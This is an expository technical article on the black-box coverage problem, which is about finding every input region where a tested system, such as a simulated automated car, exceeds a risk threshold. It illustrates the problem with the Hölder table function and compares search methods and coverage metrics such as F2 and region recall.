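# The black-box coverage problem: finding every region where a system exceeds a risk threshold

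## The safety inequality and its solution regions

In the black-box coverage problem, a tester tries to find every input for which a system's risk score exceeds a danger threshold. The tester can choose inputs and read the score for each run, but cannot look inside the system and can run it only a limited number of times. Finding one dangerous input, or even the most dangerous one, is not enough. Engineers face versions of this problem in automated driving, structural reliability and software testing, and they do not always mean the same thing by a "region" of failure.

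For example, *LAMBDA* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simulates a car driven by an automated system. The car starts at 30 metres per second. The vehicle ahead travels at 20 metres per second and, four seconds into the run, brakes to a full stop. Another vehicle follows in the next lane, 50 metres back. The car can fail to stop in time and hit the braking vehicle, or it can swerve into the next lane and be hit from behind. Different combinations of settings cause these two collisions, so they occupy different parts of the space of possible runs.

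Wu and colleagues varied two settings: the starting gap to the vehicle ahead, from 10 to 110 metres, and the speed of the vehicle behind, from 10 to 30 metres per second. They scored each run by its smallest time to collision, which for the vehicle ahead is the gap divided by the closing speed. They counted a run as critical if this score fell below 0.5 seconds, when a crash is mostly unavoidable. One run took 12 seconds of computing. To find which settings were truly critical, they ran a full grid of 100 by 100 settings, which took about 33 hours.

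### The formal problem

Write Ω for the set of all inputs that the tester may choose, here the rectangle of gaps and speeds. A *black-box function* f takes an input x from Ω and returns a risk score f(x), and the tester knows f only through the scores it returns. The *threshold* δ is the score above which an input counts as dangerous. The condition

f(x) > δ

is the *safety inequality*. (Despite the name, it is the dangerous inputs that satisfy it.) The *solution set*, Ω_δ = {x ∈ Ω : f(x) > δ}, contains every dangerous input. A *region* is one connected piece of the solution set: a path through dangerous inputs leads from any point of a region to any other point of it, and no such path leads from one region to another. The *evaluation budget* N is the number of times the tester may evaluate f. In the driving test a small time to collision means great danger, so f is the time to collision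 with its sign reversed, and δ is −0.5 seconds.

The search is a loop.

1. Choose an input x in the light of the record D, which holds all the inputs tried so far and their scores.
2. Evaluate f at x and observe the score y = f(x).
3. Add the pair (x, y) to D.
4. Stop after N evaluations. Otherwise return to step 1.

Wu and colleagues write the choice in step 1 as x = Π(D), where Π is the search method. When the budget runs out, the tester has N pairs and must estimate the whole solution set from them. Wu and colleagues do this separately from the search, by interpolating between the recorded scores and marking an input as dangerous if its interpolated score exceeds δ. On this view, a search is good if the pairs it records lead to an accurate estimate.

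The name "black-box coverage problem" dates from a 2022 preprint by Liu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues applied it to automated driving in 2024. Testers commonly treated the system under test as a black box well before 2022. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual tasks, including finding a disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. None of these tasks requires locating all the failures.

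The formal version assumes that f is deterministic, so one evaluation settles an input's status and repeating it wastes budget. Many real tests are not deterministic; a robot's legs, for example, slip a little differently each time. For such systems, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, state a closely related problem: an input counts as a failure if its *mean* score over repeated runs is at least a threshold γ, and the tester again has a fixed budget and picks each test using earlier results. The mean can hide rare bad runs. If γ is 5 and an input scores 0 in nine runs out of ten and 10 in the tenth, its mean is 1, so it counts as safe even though one run in ten goes badly wrong. Parashar and colleagues also aim for somewhat less than coverage. They seek a large and diverse collection of failures, whereas Wu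 and colleagues seek the solution set itself.

The two definitions also differ in that one uses ">" and the other "at least". If f is continuous and the inequality is strict, every dangerous input is surrounded by other dangerous inputs, so every region has some volume and a fine enough grid will hit it. With "at least", a region can be a single point, which a grid of any fineness may miss.

### A running example: the Hölder table function

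The driving test is awkward as an example because nobody can write down its f. Researchers who want to check a search method therefore also use functions with a known formula, which they hide from the method. Wu and colleagues used the Hölder table function, on the square where x₁ and x₂ both run from −10 to 10:

f(x₁, x₂) = | sin(x₁) · cos(x₂) · exp( | 1 − r/π | ) |, where r = √(x₁² + x₂²).

The sine and the cosine produce a pattern of bumps like an egg box. Once r is greater than π, the exponential makes the bumps taller towards the outside, multiplying their height by e (about 2.72) for each further π of distance from the centre. The four tallest bumps in the square are therefore near its corners, at x₁ = ±8.05502 and x₂ = ±9.66459, and each has a height of 19.2085. Many lower bumps lie between them. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at 18.

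*Some new test functions for global optimization* (Mishra, 2006) introduced the Holder table function, along with a test tube holder function and a pen holder function. The name "Holder table" therefore described a shape, and the umlaut, which suggests the mathematician Otto Hölder, was added later. Mishra's original function used two cosines and had four optima of size 26.92. The version now in use replaces the first cosine with a sine.

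How large are the regions where f exceeds 18? The curvature at a peak gives a good estimate. Away from the centre,

ln f = ln|sin x₁| + ln|cos x₂| + r/π − 1.

At a peak the second derivatives of this expression are about −1.03 in the x₁ direction and −1.05 in the x₂ direction. The first derivatives vanish there, so the second derivatives of f itself are these numbers multiplied by the height 19.21, which gives about −19.7 and −20.2. For a small step (d₁, d₂) away from the peak, then,

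f ≈ 19.21 − 9.86 d₁² − 10.08 d₂²,

if one ignores a very small cross term. The score has fallen to 18 where 9.86 d₁² + 10.08 d₂² = 1.21. This is an ellipse, nearly a circle, with half-widths of about 0.35 in both directions. Its area is π × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.38, and the area of the square is 400. Each region thus fills about 0.1% of the square, and the whole solution set about 0.4%. (The regions just touch the sides of the square at x₂ = ±10, where f reaches 18.02, but the sides cut off almost nothing.)

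### How the threshold changes the count

The count of four regions depends on both the function and the threshold δ. Changing δ gives quite different counts for the same function on the same square.

| Threshold δ | Number of regions | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | about 0.4% |
| 15 | 8 | about 1.2% |
| 0 | 56 | all of it except a grid of lines |
| −1 | 1 | all of it |

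At a threshold of 15, the four original regions have each grown to about 0.3% of the square, and four thin strips have appeared on the sides x₁ = 10 and x₁ = −10, close to the corners. On the side x₁ = 10, the function reaches about 16.3 at x₂ ≈ ±9.64, so the strips exist for any threshold below that value. At 15, each strip is about 0.75 long and at most 0.04 wide, and covers 0.006% of the square, about a fiftieth of the area of the large region next to it. A tester who knew only that the function has four peaks would have no reason to look for the strips.

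The strips are there because of where the square ends. The documentation of cbx, a Python library of optimisation methods, warns that the function takes more extreme values on a larger domain. There is a peak of about 39 just outside the square, near x₁ = 11.2 and x₂ = 9.6, and the strip is the lower part of its slope. If the tester widened the square by only 0.1 on each side, this peak would add new regions at the threshold of 18 too. The limits of Ω usually depend on someone's judgement about which inputs are worth considering, and in this example the count is very sensitive to them.

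The last two rows of the table follow from the zeros of f. The function is exactly zero along the lines where sin(x₁) = 0 or cos(x₂) = 0. There are seven such lines in one direction and six in the other, and they cut the square into 8 × 7 = 56 cells. At δ = 0 each cell is a separate region. At any negative threshold the lines themselves satisfy the inequality, and everything joins up. (Here the pedantry about ">" matters after all. With "at least 0", the 56 regions would be one.)

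In general, regions can appear, grow and merge as the threshold falls, but they never split. *Towards Computing Average Merge Tree Based on the Interleaving Distance* (2026) describes the equivalent process for sets where a function lies *below* a rising level, in which pieces appear at local minima and merge at saddle points. For sets above a falling threshold, pieces appear at local maxima instead. *Topological Equivalence of Spectral and Density Cluster Hierarchies* (2026) records the merging with the *merge height* of two points, the highest level at which both lie in the same connected piece. Any two of the four tallest peaks of the Hölder table function have a merge height of 0, so their regions stay separate at every positive threshold.

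Few real systems are this simple. Wu and colleagues describe the critical areas in their driving test as "almost connected", and a slightly more cautious limit than 0.5 seconds would probably have joined some of them. The grid also can't show whether very close areas are separate. Its points are about 1 metre apart in the gap and 0.2 metres per second apart in speed, so it could miss a narrower strip of safe settings between two areas.

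### Regions and failure modes

A region need not correspond to a single *failure mode*, which is a way the system fails, distinguished by its cause. In the driving test, hitting the vehicle ahead and swerving in front of the vehicle behind are two failure modes. The regions depend only on the number f returns, which doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

Suppose that f₁ scores the danger from ahead and f₂ the danger from behind, and that the tester sees whichever is greater, f = max(f₁, f₂). An input is dangerous if either score exceeds δ, so the solution set is the union of the two separate solution sets:

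{f > δ} = {f₁ > δ} ∪ {f₂ > δ}.

If the two sets on the right overlap, a region from each merges into one connected region with two causes. The tester can find that region, map it accurately, trace it to one cause and never learn of the other. If the engineers then remove only the first cause, the second set remains, and part of the region is as dangerous as before.

The four-branch function, a standard benchmark in structural reliability, is an extreme example. It represents a series system with four components, which fails as soon as any one of them fails. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes a closed safe region with an open failure region outside it. The failing inputs surround the safe ones, so a path through failing inputs connects any two of them. By the definition used here, they form a single region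 with four causes. Yet *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024) describes the same benchmark as having "four distinct failure regions", and *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023) describes it as having four failure modes.

This is defensible in reliability engineering, where engineers want the probability of failure and assume that inputs near the centre are far more likely than inputs far out. Nearly all of the probability then sits in the parts of the failing area closest to the centre, one for each branch. Some papers go further and use "failure mode" for a single point. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses it for the point on the boundary between safety and failure where a probability density is greatest. The coverage problem as Wu and colleagues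 state it does not involve probabilities. Every dangerous input counts equally, however unlikely, so the solution set includes the far-out inputs that connect the four branches.

One cause can also produce many regions. Software testers have long studied this, because a single wrong line in a program can cause failures in odd places. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes three patterns of failing inputs: *block*, one or a few compact areas; *strip*, a long narrow band; and *point*, scattered inputs. Blocks and strips seem to be more common than points. A line of code that fails only when both of its inputs are multiples of ten produces the point pattern. If each input is a whole number from 1 to 100, exactly 100 input pairs fail, and no two are adjacent, yet correcting that one line fixes them all. Engineering benchmarks can behave in the same way. The modified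 Rastrigin function in *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) is a single failure criterion with many separate failure regions.

The numbers also differ in the driving test, where Wu and colleagues name two dangers but their grid shows three main critical areas. The scores alone do not show which danger causes which area, or whether one area contains both, so someone has to watch the runs to find out.

For some systems, the tester must decide what "connected" means before counting regions. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) defines a failure region as a group of failure-causing inputs that cluster together, which leaves open how close together they must be. If the inputs are whole numbers, the tester has to choose which ones count as neighbours. Text is harder because sentences have no obvious neighbours. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which concerns errors of language models, distinguishes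 a "failure case", a single input that gets a wrong answer, from a "failure mode", a pattern that recurs across related inputs. It finds these patterns by representing the failure cases numerically and looking for coherent regions in the resulting space. A different representation could give different regions from the same failures.

### Adding an input parameter

The number of regions depends, finally, on which parameters the tester varies. Take a function of one parameter, f(x) = 1 − (x² − 1)², with a threshold of 0.5. The inequality holds when x² lies between 0.29 and 1.71, so there are two regions, one from −1.31 to −0.54 and the other from 0.54 to 1.31, with safe inputs between them. Now suppose that the tester had been holding a second parameter z at zero, and that the full function is

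f(x, z) = 1 − (x² + z² − 1)².

When z can vary, the solution set is a ring around the origin with an inner radius of 0.54 and an outer radius of 1.31. The two regions that seemed separate are where the line z = 0 crosses the ring.

Adding z as a parameter can join dangerous regions but cannot split one, because any path of dangerous inputs between two points at a fixed z still exists when z can vary. It can also add regions that lie entirely at other values of z, which the original tests never reached.

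The driving test has six parameters, of which Wu and colleagues fixed four: the starting speeds of the car and of the vehicle ahead, the distance to the vehicle behind, and the moment of braking. They say they chose the two to vary from their own knowledge of the situation. The three critical areas therefore lie in one two-dimensional slice of a six-dimensional space. Because the areas almost touch within that slice, a small change in a fixed parameter, such as starting the vehicle behind 40 metres back instead of 50, might well connect them, but nobody has run the grid of tests needed to check.

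## Why finding the worst case is not enough

An optimiser is a program that searches for the input with the highest score. In the driving test, it would return one pair of settings, the gap and speed that give the smallest time to collision. Wu and colleagues argue that finding this single worst case is not enough for a safety evaluation.

1. The solution set can have several regions.
2. The location of the highest score gives no information about the regions that do not contain it.
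3. People who repair a system, or assess its risk, need to know about all the regions.
4. Therefore one optimum is not enough.

The driving test and the Hölder table function both have several regions, and a tester can't infer the others from the location of the maximum. We can show this for a threshold of 18 by building a second function g from the Hölder table function f. In the cell around the peak at (8.06, 9.66), g equals f. Everywhere else, g is the smaller of f and 17. There is no jump at the edges of the cell because f is zero there. Both functions reach their maximum of 19.2085 at this peak, so an optimiser that returns this point gives the same answer for both, even though f has four dangerous regions and g has only one. Someone who knew the formula for f could find the other three peaks by changing the sign of x₁ or x₂, which leaves f the same, but a black-box tester doesn't have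 the formula.

According to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, engineers use failures to find flaws and fix them in the next version, and outside organisations test systems for regulation or risk assessment. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue that failures from across the failing region reveal more causes than failures from one corner of it. In the driving test, engineers who knew only about collisions with the vehicle ahead might make the car swerve sooner and so cause more collisions with the vehicle behind.

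### When the maximum is enough

A proof that the highest score anywhere in Ω is at most δ settles the safety question, because it shows that no input satisfies f(x) > δ and the solution set is empty. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) states the same fact for neural networks. Each input gets a score for how well the network's output meets a requirement, and violations get negative scores. The network meets the requirement for every input if and only if the lowest score is not negative. For some common kinds of network, a solver with access to the weights can compute the lowest score and prove that it is the lowest.

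A black-box tester can rarely obtain such a proof, because the best score in N runs is only a lower limit on the true maximum. If the best score on the Hölder table function is 17.9, the maximum could be 17.9 or anything higher. If the best score is 18.5, the tester knows that the solution set is not empty. Raising the best score from 18.5 to 19.2 identifies a worse case, but it doesn't reveal how many regions the set contains or how large they are.

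### Four goals of testing

Some testers don't need the whole solution set. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks in black-box safety testing, and coverage is a fourth. Two of their tasks need a probability density p(x), which describes how often each input occurs in real use. For the table below, we assume that x₁ and x₂ are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, cut off at the edges of the square.

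| Goal | Required output | Answer for the Hölder table function, δ = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any one x with f(x) > δ | (8, 9.5), which scores 18.9 |
| Most likely failure | The x with the greatest p(x) among those with f(x) > δ | About (7.83, 9.40), or one of its three mirror images |
| Failure probability | The total probability of all x with f(x) > δ | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Coverage | The solution set Ω_δ | Four near-circles of radius 0.35, one around each tall peak |

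The most likely failure lies on the edge of a region, at the point nearest the centre of the square, while the worst case lies in the middle of the region, so an optimiser set up to find one will not return the other.

Finding the worst case is not one of the three tasks. Corso and colleagues use the score mainly to guide a search towards failures that random testing would take too long to find. One of their formulas for finding the most likely failure uses the score only for safe inputs, which it rates by how close they come to failing. It rates failing inputs only by how probable they are, regardless of how badly they fail.

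These tasks are still standard. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses them to describe tests of a ship's collision-avoidance system. It presents the set of all counterexamples as an equivalent way of writing the falsification task. The two are not really equivalent, because a single counterexample completes the falsification task.

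A tester who has the solution set and p(x) can work out the other three answers without running the system again. The reverse does not hold: nobody can reconstruct the four circles from "1 in 9,000". Coverage gives the most information, and it also takes the most evaluations. (Corso and colleagues do discuss "coverage", but they mean how well the tests fill the space of possible inputs, which helps a tester decide when to stop.)

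### Finding every optimum

*Multimodal optimisation* looks for many optima instead of one, so it comes closer to coverage, but its definition varies. *Seeking Multiple Solutions* (Li, Epitropakis and colleagues, 2016) defines it as locating every input that reaches the highest possible score, though it allows a looser version that includes good but lower optima. *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics* (2025) describes the wider goal of finding as many local optima as possible.

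The main technique is *niching*, which was developed for evolutionary algorithms in the 1970s. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs, makes new candidates by altering and combining old ones, and discards those with low scores. The population tends to gather on one peak, and niching counteracts this by making candidates compete mainly with their neighbours.

In *fitness sharing*, the algorithm lowers a candidate's score if other candidates are close by. A simple version divides the score by the number of candidates within a fixed distance, the *niche radius*. Ten candidates crowded onto a peak of 19 then score 1.9 each, while a lone candidate on a peak of 10 still scores 10. In *crowding*, each new candidate replaces the most similar one in a small sample of the population. Li and colleagues report that the original version could not keep candidates on more than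 two of five peaks, because chance errors in replacement removed them from the rest. In a later version, *deterministic crowding*, each new candidate competes with a similar parent. This version can keep candidates on several peaks and needs no niche radius.

Even a perfect niching method would not solve the coverage problem. If it searches for global optima, it misses any region with a lower peak. The Hölder table function has eight regions above a threshold of 15, but the four thin strips at the sides reach only 16.3, so a search for peaks of 19.2 returns the four corners and misses the strips. In a real system, two regions will rarely have equal peaks, so a search for global optima would usually return only one input.

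A method that looks for all local optima instead finds far too many. Each of the 56 cells of the Hölder table function contains at least one local peak, but only four cells contain any point above a threshold of 18. Whether the method looks for the worst case or for all local optima, it returns only points. These do not show how far the region around each peak extends, so the tester still does not know which gaps and speeds to avoid.

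A simple change to the score seems to remove these faults. Replace f(x) by the *clipped* score

min(f(x), δ),

which equals f below the threshold and δ everywhere else. All dangerous inputs now tie for the highest score. The strips count as much as the corners, and the lower bumps do not count at all. The global optima are exactly the inputs with f(x) ≥ δ, so finding *all* of them is the coverage problem itself, apart from the inputs that score exactly δ.

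This restates the problem but does not make it easier. Once an optimiser has evaluated one dangerous input, it has reached the highest possible score. The score then gives no advantage to either leaving that region or staying in it, but many optimisers choose new inputs close to the best ones so far, so they stay. Wu and colleagues make much the same point without clipping the score. They say that any input above the threshold can count as globally optimal, and that how to keep an optimiser from getting trapped in one such optimum is an open question.

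Niching only partly helps with a clipped score. Deterministic crowding replaces a parent only if the new candidate scores strictly higher, so inside a dangerous region, where all scores are equal, every candidate stays where it first landed. Fitness sharing should do better because it would push the candidates apart, but it depends on a niche radius, which Li and colleagues report is hard to set without knowing the function in advance. A single radius is likely to fail if the optima are unevenly spaced. At a threshold of 15, each corner region is about fifty times as large as a strip, so the radius would also have to suit regions of very different sizes.

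### Repairing one failure at a time

Instead of finding all the regions at once, an engineer could find the worst failure, repair it, and search again until none are left. Boetius and colleagues study this loop for neural networks. In each round, a *verifier*, a program that is guaranteed to find a violation if there is one, looks for the worst violation. A repair step then adjusts the network to correct every violation found so far. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

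Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for some simple models, such as linear regression models and linear classifiers. They also proved that it can run forever if the inputs are unbounded, or if the verifier may return any violation rather than the worst one. They could not determine whether it always ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, the usual case in practice.

Their experiments were more encouraging. The networks they repaired included some for aircraft collision avoidance and one that recognises handwritten digits. Repair succeeded sooner when the verifier stopped at the first violation than when it searched for the worst one. Stopping early often meant more rounds, but each round took less time.

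The reply holds when the tester has a verifier, but a black-box tester does not. The black-box tester's loop stops when a search of N runs finds no failure. Whether this shows the system is safe depends on how thoroughly that last search covered the inputs, which is still the coverage problem.

The loop also takes many runs. Every repair changes f, so the scores in the record D describe the old system and the tester has to run the new one. If each repair removed one corner region of the Hölder table function at a threshold of 18, the tester would need four rounds to remove them all and would find nothing in a fifth. An outside assessor usually cannot repair the system at all.

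### Relying on the failure probability

A regulator deciding whether to accept a system may care only about how often it fails in use. The failure probability is then the right output, and the regulator can ignore regions that real inputs almost never reach. This is a fair objection to the coverage problem, which treats every dangerous input as equally important.

Estimating a small probability, however, usually means finding the regions anyway. Ordinary random testing would see very few failures, so testers use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a different density q(x), under which failures are more common, and then correct for the change:

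failure probability ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that failed.

The correction works only if q gives some weight to every failing input that can occur in use. If q leaves out a whole region of failing inputs, the estimate will be too low. Corso and colleagues give the ideal q, which is zero for safe inputs and proportional to p for failing ones. The estimate would then have no random error, but a tester would need to know the solution set to construct this q.

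The failure probability also depends on p. In the example above, the four corner regions had a total probability of about 1 in 9,000. If every input in the square were equally likely, their total probability would be about 1 in 260. A carmaker that starts selling in a country with different traffic needs a new probability, but the solution set stays the same if the car is unchanged. Some systems have no model of p, so the tester cannot calculate a failure probability for them.

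### Restarting the optimiser

A tester can restart an optimiser from many random inputs and collect everything it finds. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) acknowledges that ordinary optimisers with restarts might solve the multimodal problem. But *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) notes that repeated runs may not find all the optima, because details such as the choice of starting population can favour some over others.

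The Hölder table function gives an idea of how many evaluations an optimiser needs to find every region. Suppose the optimiser only climbs uphill in small steps. It can't cross the lines where f is zero, so it reaches a corner peak only if it starts in the same cell as that peak. Each corner cell measures 3.14 by 2.15 and fills 1.7% of the square. On average, the tester needs about 124 random starts to land in all four corner cells. If each climb takes 20 evaluations, that is about 2,500 evaluations, most of them on bumps that never reach 18. The tester ends up with a handful of points near the top of each region and very little information about its edges.

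Better optimisers also miss regions. Wu and colleagues ran several on the Hölder table function and plotted where the first 1,500 samples fell. TuRBO, a method with built-in restarts, and a genetic algorithm each found two of the four regions. LaMCTS, which divides up the space as it searches, found only one because of sampling bias. Standard Bayesian optimisation and differential evolution reached all four, but wasted many samples on lower peaks. TuRBO's results varied widely over ten repetitions, so a tester could not rely on a single run.

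Sorokin and colleagues examined whether optimising several scores at once spreads a search out more. *Pareto optimisation* looks for inputs at which no score can improve without another getting worse. They argue that these inputs form a set with fewer dimensions than the failing area, so they cannot fill it, just as a curve cannot fill a two-dimensional patch. That argument covers only where the search ends up, but a tester also keeps the inputs evaluated along the way, so the experiments matter more.

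The experiments covered an automated parking system and a program that recognises handwritten digits. The parking tests varied the speed of the car, the speed of a pedestrian crossing its path and the moment the pedestrian sets off. Each system was tested under three definitions of failure, from loose to strict. None of the three Pareto-based algorithms covered the failing inputs better than random search. Adding diversity mechanisms to one of them, NSGA-II, closed about half of the gap on average. In the parking tests, though, random search beat standard NSGA-II under only one definition of failure. The two methods tied under the other definitions, which had smaller failing areas, so random search may lose its advantage where failures are very rare.

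### A driving test with two kinds of failure

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) show how a search can settle on one kind of failure and miss another. They tested a program that plans a car's movements on a straight two-lane highway. The car starts behind another vehicle and can follow or overtake it to avoid a collision. They chose 11 values each for the car's speed, the other vehicle's speed and the starting gap, and ran all 1,331 combinations as a baseline.

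The program failed in two ways. In 56 runs the car left the road, and in another 52 the planner could not find any valid plan for the starting situation, so the car never moved. Awasthi and colleagues grouped the runs by their outcomes rather than by their inputs, so these two clusters are closer to failure modes than to regions.

They then checked whether Bayesian optimisation could find at least one failure of each kind within 150 runs. This method fits a Gaussian process to the runs made so far and uses this statistical model of f, which is fast to evaluate, to choose the next run. Each search began with 15 runs spread over the space. They compared two risk scores and two acquisition functions (rules for choosing the next run), with ten searches for each combination.

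| Risk score | Acquisition function | Searches that missed a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest sideways displacement | Probability of improvement | 5 of 10 |
| Greatest sideways displacement | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |
| Whether the planner found a plan | Probability of improvement | 2 of 10 |
| Whether the planner found a plan | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |

*Probability of improvement* picks the input most likely to beat the best score so far. In the search that Awasthi and colleagues plotted for the first row, it found a case where the car left the road and then kept testing close to it. *Thompson sampling* moves around more, because it draws a random function consistent with the results so far and tests the input where that function is highest. Even with only ten searches per row, five misses against none is fairly good evidence that the rule matters, because a gap that large would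 arise about 3% of the time if the two rules were equally good, but two misses against none could easily be chance.

The choice of score was also to blame. A run counted as leaving the road if the sideways displacement exceeded 3.5 metres. When the planner found no plan, the car stayed at its starting position, and the displacement was 1.75 metres. All 52 of those failures therefore scored as safe and fell outside the solution set {f > 3.5}, so even a search that covered that set perfectly could have missed them. The searches with Thompson sampling found them only because they also tested inputs that the score gave no reason to suspect.

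The problem grew when Awasthi and colleagues added parameters for the car's position in its lane, the wind and the grip of the road. The baseline took 19,800 runs. The car left the road in 6,174 of these, and the planner found no plan in 720. With the displacement score and Thompson sampling, one search needed 472 runs to find the rarer kind of failure. Alternating between the two scores at each step reduced both the average number of runs and the variation between searches.

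Each search stopped when it had found one failure in each cluster or reached its limit on runs. This rule was possible only because the baseline had already shown that there were two clusters. A tester without a baseline could have stopped after finding the car leaving the road.

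## How coverage is measured

Awasthi and colleagues set their search to stop once it had found one failure from every known cluster. This rule is a simple measure of coverage that counts a single failure at the edge of a large region as much as a full map of that region. Wu and colleagues also wanted to measure how well a region had been mapped, so they used a score designed for binary classifiers in machine learning.

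### The F2 score

The calculation starts from the record of N evaluations.

1. Interpolate linearly between the evaluated inputs to get an estimated score for every other input. In two dimensions, this joins neighbouring evaluated inputs into triangles and lays a flat sheet over each one.
2. Lay a regular grid over Ω, and mark each grid point as dangerous if its estimated score exceeds δ.
3. Compare the marks with the true values of f at the same grid points.
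4. Count the true positives TP (dangerous and marked), the false negatives FN (dangerous but unmarked) and the false positives FP (safe but marked).
5. Compute the recall R = TP/(TP + FN) and the precision P = TP/(TP + FP), and combine them:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

(The diagram in Wu and colleagues' paper labels the false positives "False Negative", which is a misprint.)

Recall is the share of the dangerous grid points that the tester has marked, so it is the part of the score closest to coverage. It isn't enough alone because, as Wu and colleagues point out, anyone can reach a recall of 1 by marking the whole space. Writing F2 in terms of the counts shows how the two parts trade off:

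F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP).

A missed dangerous point adds four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm. This suits safety testing, where missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but the factor of four is a convention, not an estimate of how much worse it is.

The first four rows below are for the Hölder table function at a threshold of 18, where about 0.4% of the square is dangerous. The last row is for a different system, in which a fifth of the space is dangerous.

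| What the tester marks | Recall | Precision | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region of four, perfectly | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Two regions of four, perfectly | 0.50 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Three regions of four, perfectly | 0.75 | 1 | 0.79 |
| The whole square | 1 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| The whole space, if a fifth of it is dangerous | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

An F2 score means little unless one knows s, the dangerous share of the space, because a tester who marks the whole space as dangerous always scores 5s/(4s + 1). That score is almost zero on the Hölder table function but 0.56 on the other system, the same as for a tester who maps two of four equal regions perfectly. Wu and colleagues say that the critical areas in their driving test fill a large percentage of the space, which makes high scores easier to reach there.

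F2 is not a percentage of anything, although Wu and colleagues describe a score of 0.95 as "95% coverage". A map can get that score with perfect precision and a recall of 0.94, or with perfect recall and a precision of 0.79, in which case about one in five of the inputs it marks is safe.

### What the interpolator and the grid contribute

F2 measures the quality of a map, but the search supplies only part of it. An example is three evaluations along a line through a corner peak of the Hölder table function, with x₂ fixed at 9.665.

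| x₁ | 7.055 | 8.055 | 9.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 11.2 | 19.2 | 8.7 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives a region above 18 that is 0.27 wide. A parabola through the same points gives a width of 0.74, and the true width is 0.70. Both estimates use the same search results, so the difference between them comes from the interpolation method.

If the straight lines shrink the region equally in the other direction, the marked area is about 15% of the true area. A search that found all four peaks but left such wide gaps around them would then have a recall of 0.15 and an F2 of 0.18, lower than the 0.29 for finding a single region and mapping it perfectly.

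Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tester can choose an interpolator to suit the problem. They used the same simple one for every search method, which makes their comparison fair, but a different interpolator could change the ranking. Methods that test near the edges of regions tend to score higher with linear interpolation, because those tests correct errors it would otherwise make there.

The grid also affects the measured recall. With 100 points along each side, as in the driving test, each corner region of the Hölder table function contains about nine grid points, so marking one point wrongly changes the overall recall by almost three percentage points. A threshold of 15 also produces the four thin strips, which are at most 0.04 wide. If the outermost grid points lie exactly on the sides of the square, three or four of them land on each strip and represent about six times its true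 area. If the grid points lie at the centres of their cells, the nearest are 0.1 from the sides and none land on a strip. The strips are then left out of the "truth", so missing them does not lower a search's recall.

### Counting and weighting regions

Region recall ignores the map and counts regions:

region recall = (regions with at least one evaluated input inside) / (all regions).

Multimodal optimisation has long used a similar measure, the *peak ratio*. *An improved clustering-based multi-swarm PSO using local diversification and topology information* (2025) defines it as the share of all known global optima that an algorithm finds, averaged over several runs. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015) counts a peak as found only if a candidate lies within a distance of 0.1. The competition rules in *Benchmarking HillVallEA for the GECCO 2019 Competition on Multimodal Optimization*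 (2019) use five levels of accuracy, from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

These rules are too strict for measuring coverage. A corner region of the Hölder table function has a radius of about 0.35, so the distance rule accepts only the central 8% of its area. If the accuracy levels apply to the score, the tightest one requires a candidate's score to be within 0.001 of the peak score. Any evaluation inside a region shows that the system exceeds the risk threshold there, so region recall should count that region as found.

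The competition also penalises algorithms for returning points that are not distinct global optima. The success rate is the number of distinct global optima returned divided by the total number of points returned. For the Hölder table function, an algorithm that returns ten points, including all four global optima, has a peak ratio of 1 and a success rate of 0.4. The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, is 0.57. F1 resembles F2 but counts peaks instead of grid points and gives peak ratio and success rate equal weight.

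Region recall treats a huge region and a tiny one alike, while ordinary recall treats every dangerous input alike. A tester may want neither, and can instead give each input a weight w(x):

weighted recall = (total weight of the dangerous inputs marked) / (total weight of all dangerous inputs).

If w(x) is the probability density p(x), weighted recall is the share of the failure probability that the tester has located. In the earlier example, the four corner regions had a total probability of about 1 in 9,000, split equally by symmetry. A tester who maps three of them has a weighted recall of 0.75 and misses the fourth, which has a probability of about 1 in 36,000.

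If w(x) is f(x) − δ, severe failures count for more. At a threshold of 15, the corner regions exceed the threshold by up to 4.2 and the strips by at most 1.3, so the strips, which already count for little because of their small area, count for even less. Multiplying this weight by a likelihood weight gives priority to failures that are both likely and severe.

### Distances and neighbourhoods

Another approach measures the volume of the *symmetric difference* between the marked set M and the solution set Ω_δ, which contains all inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets. This measure gives missed dangers and false alarms equal weight, so it works badly when danger is rare. On the Hölder table function, for example, marking nothing gives an error of only 0.4% of the square.

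The *Hausdorff distance* depends on the worst single error. It is the largest distance from any dangerous input to the nearest marked input, or from any marked input to the nearest dangerous one. If a tester maps three corner regions perfectly and misses the fourth, the distance is 16.1. If the tester maps all four but wrongly marks one point at the centre of the square, the distance is still 12.2, although the second map is far better.

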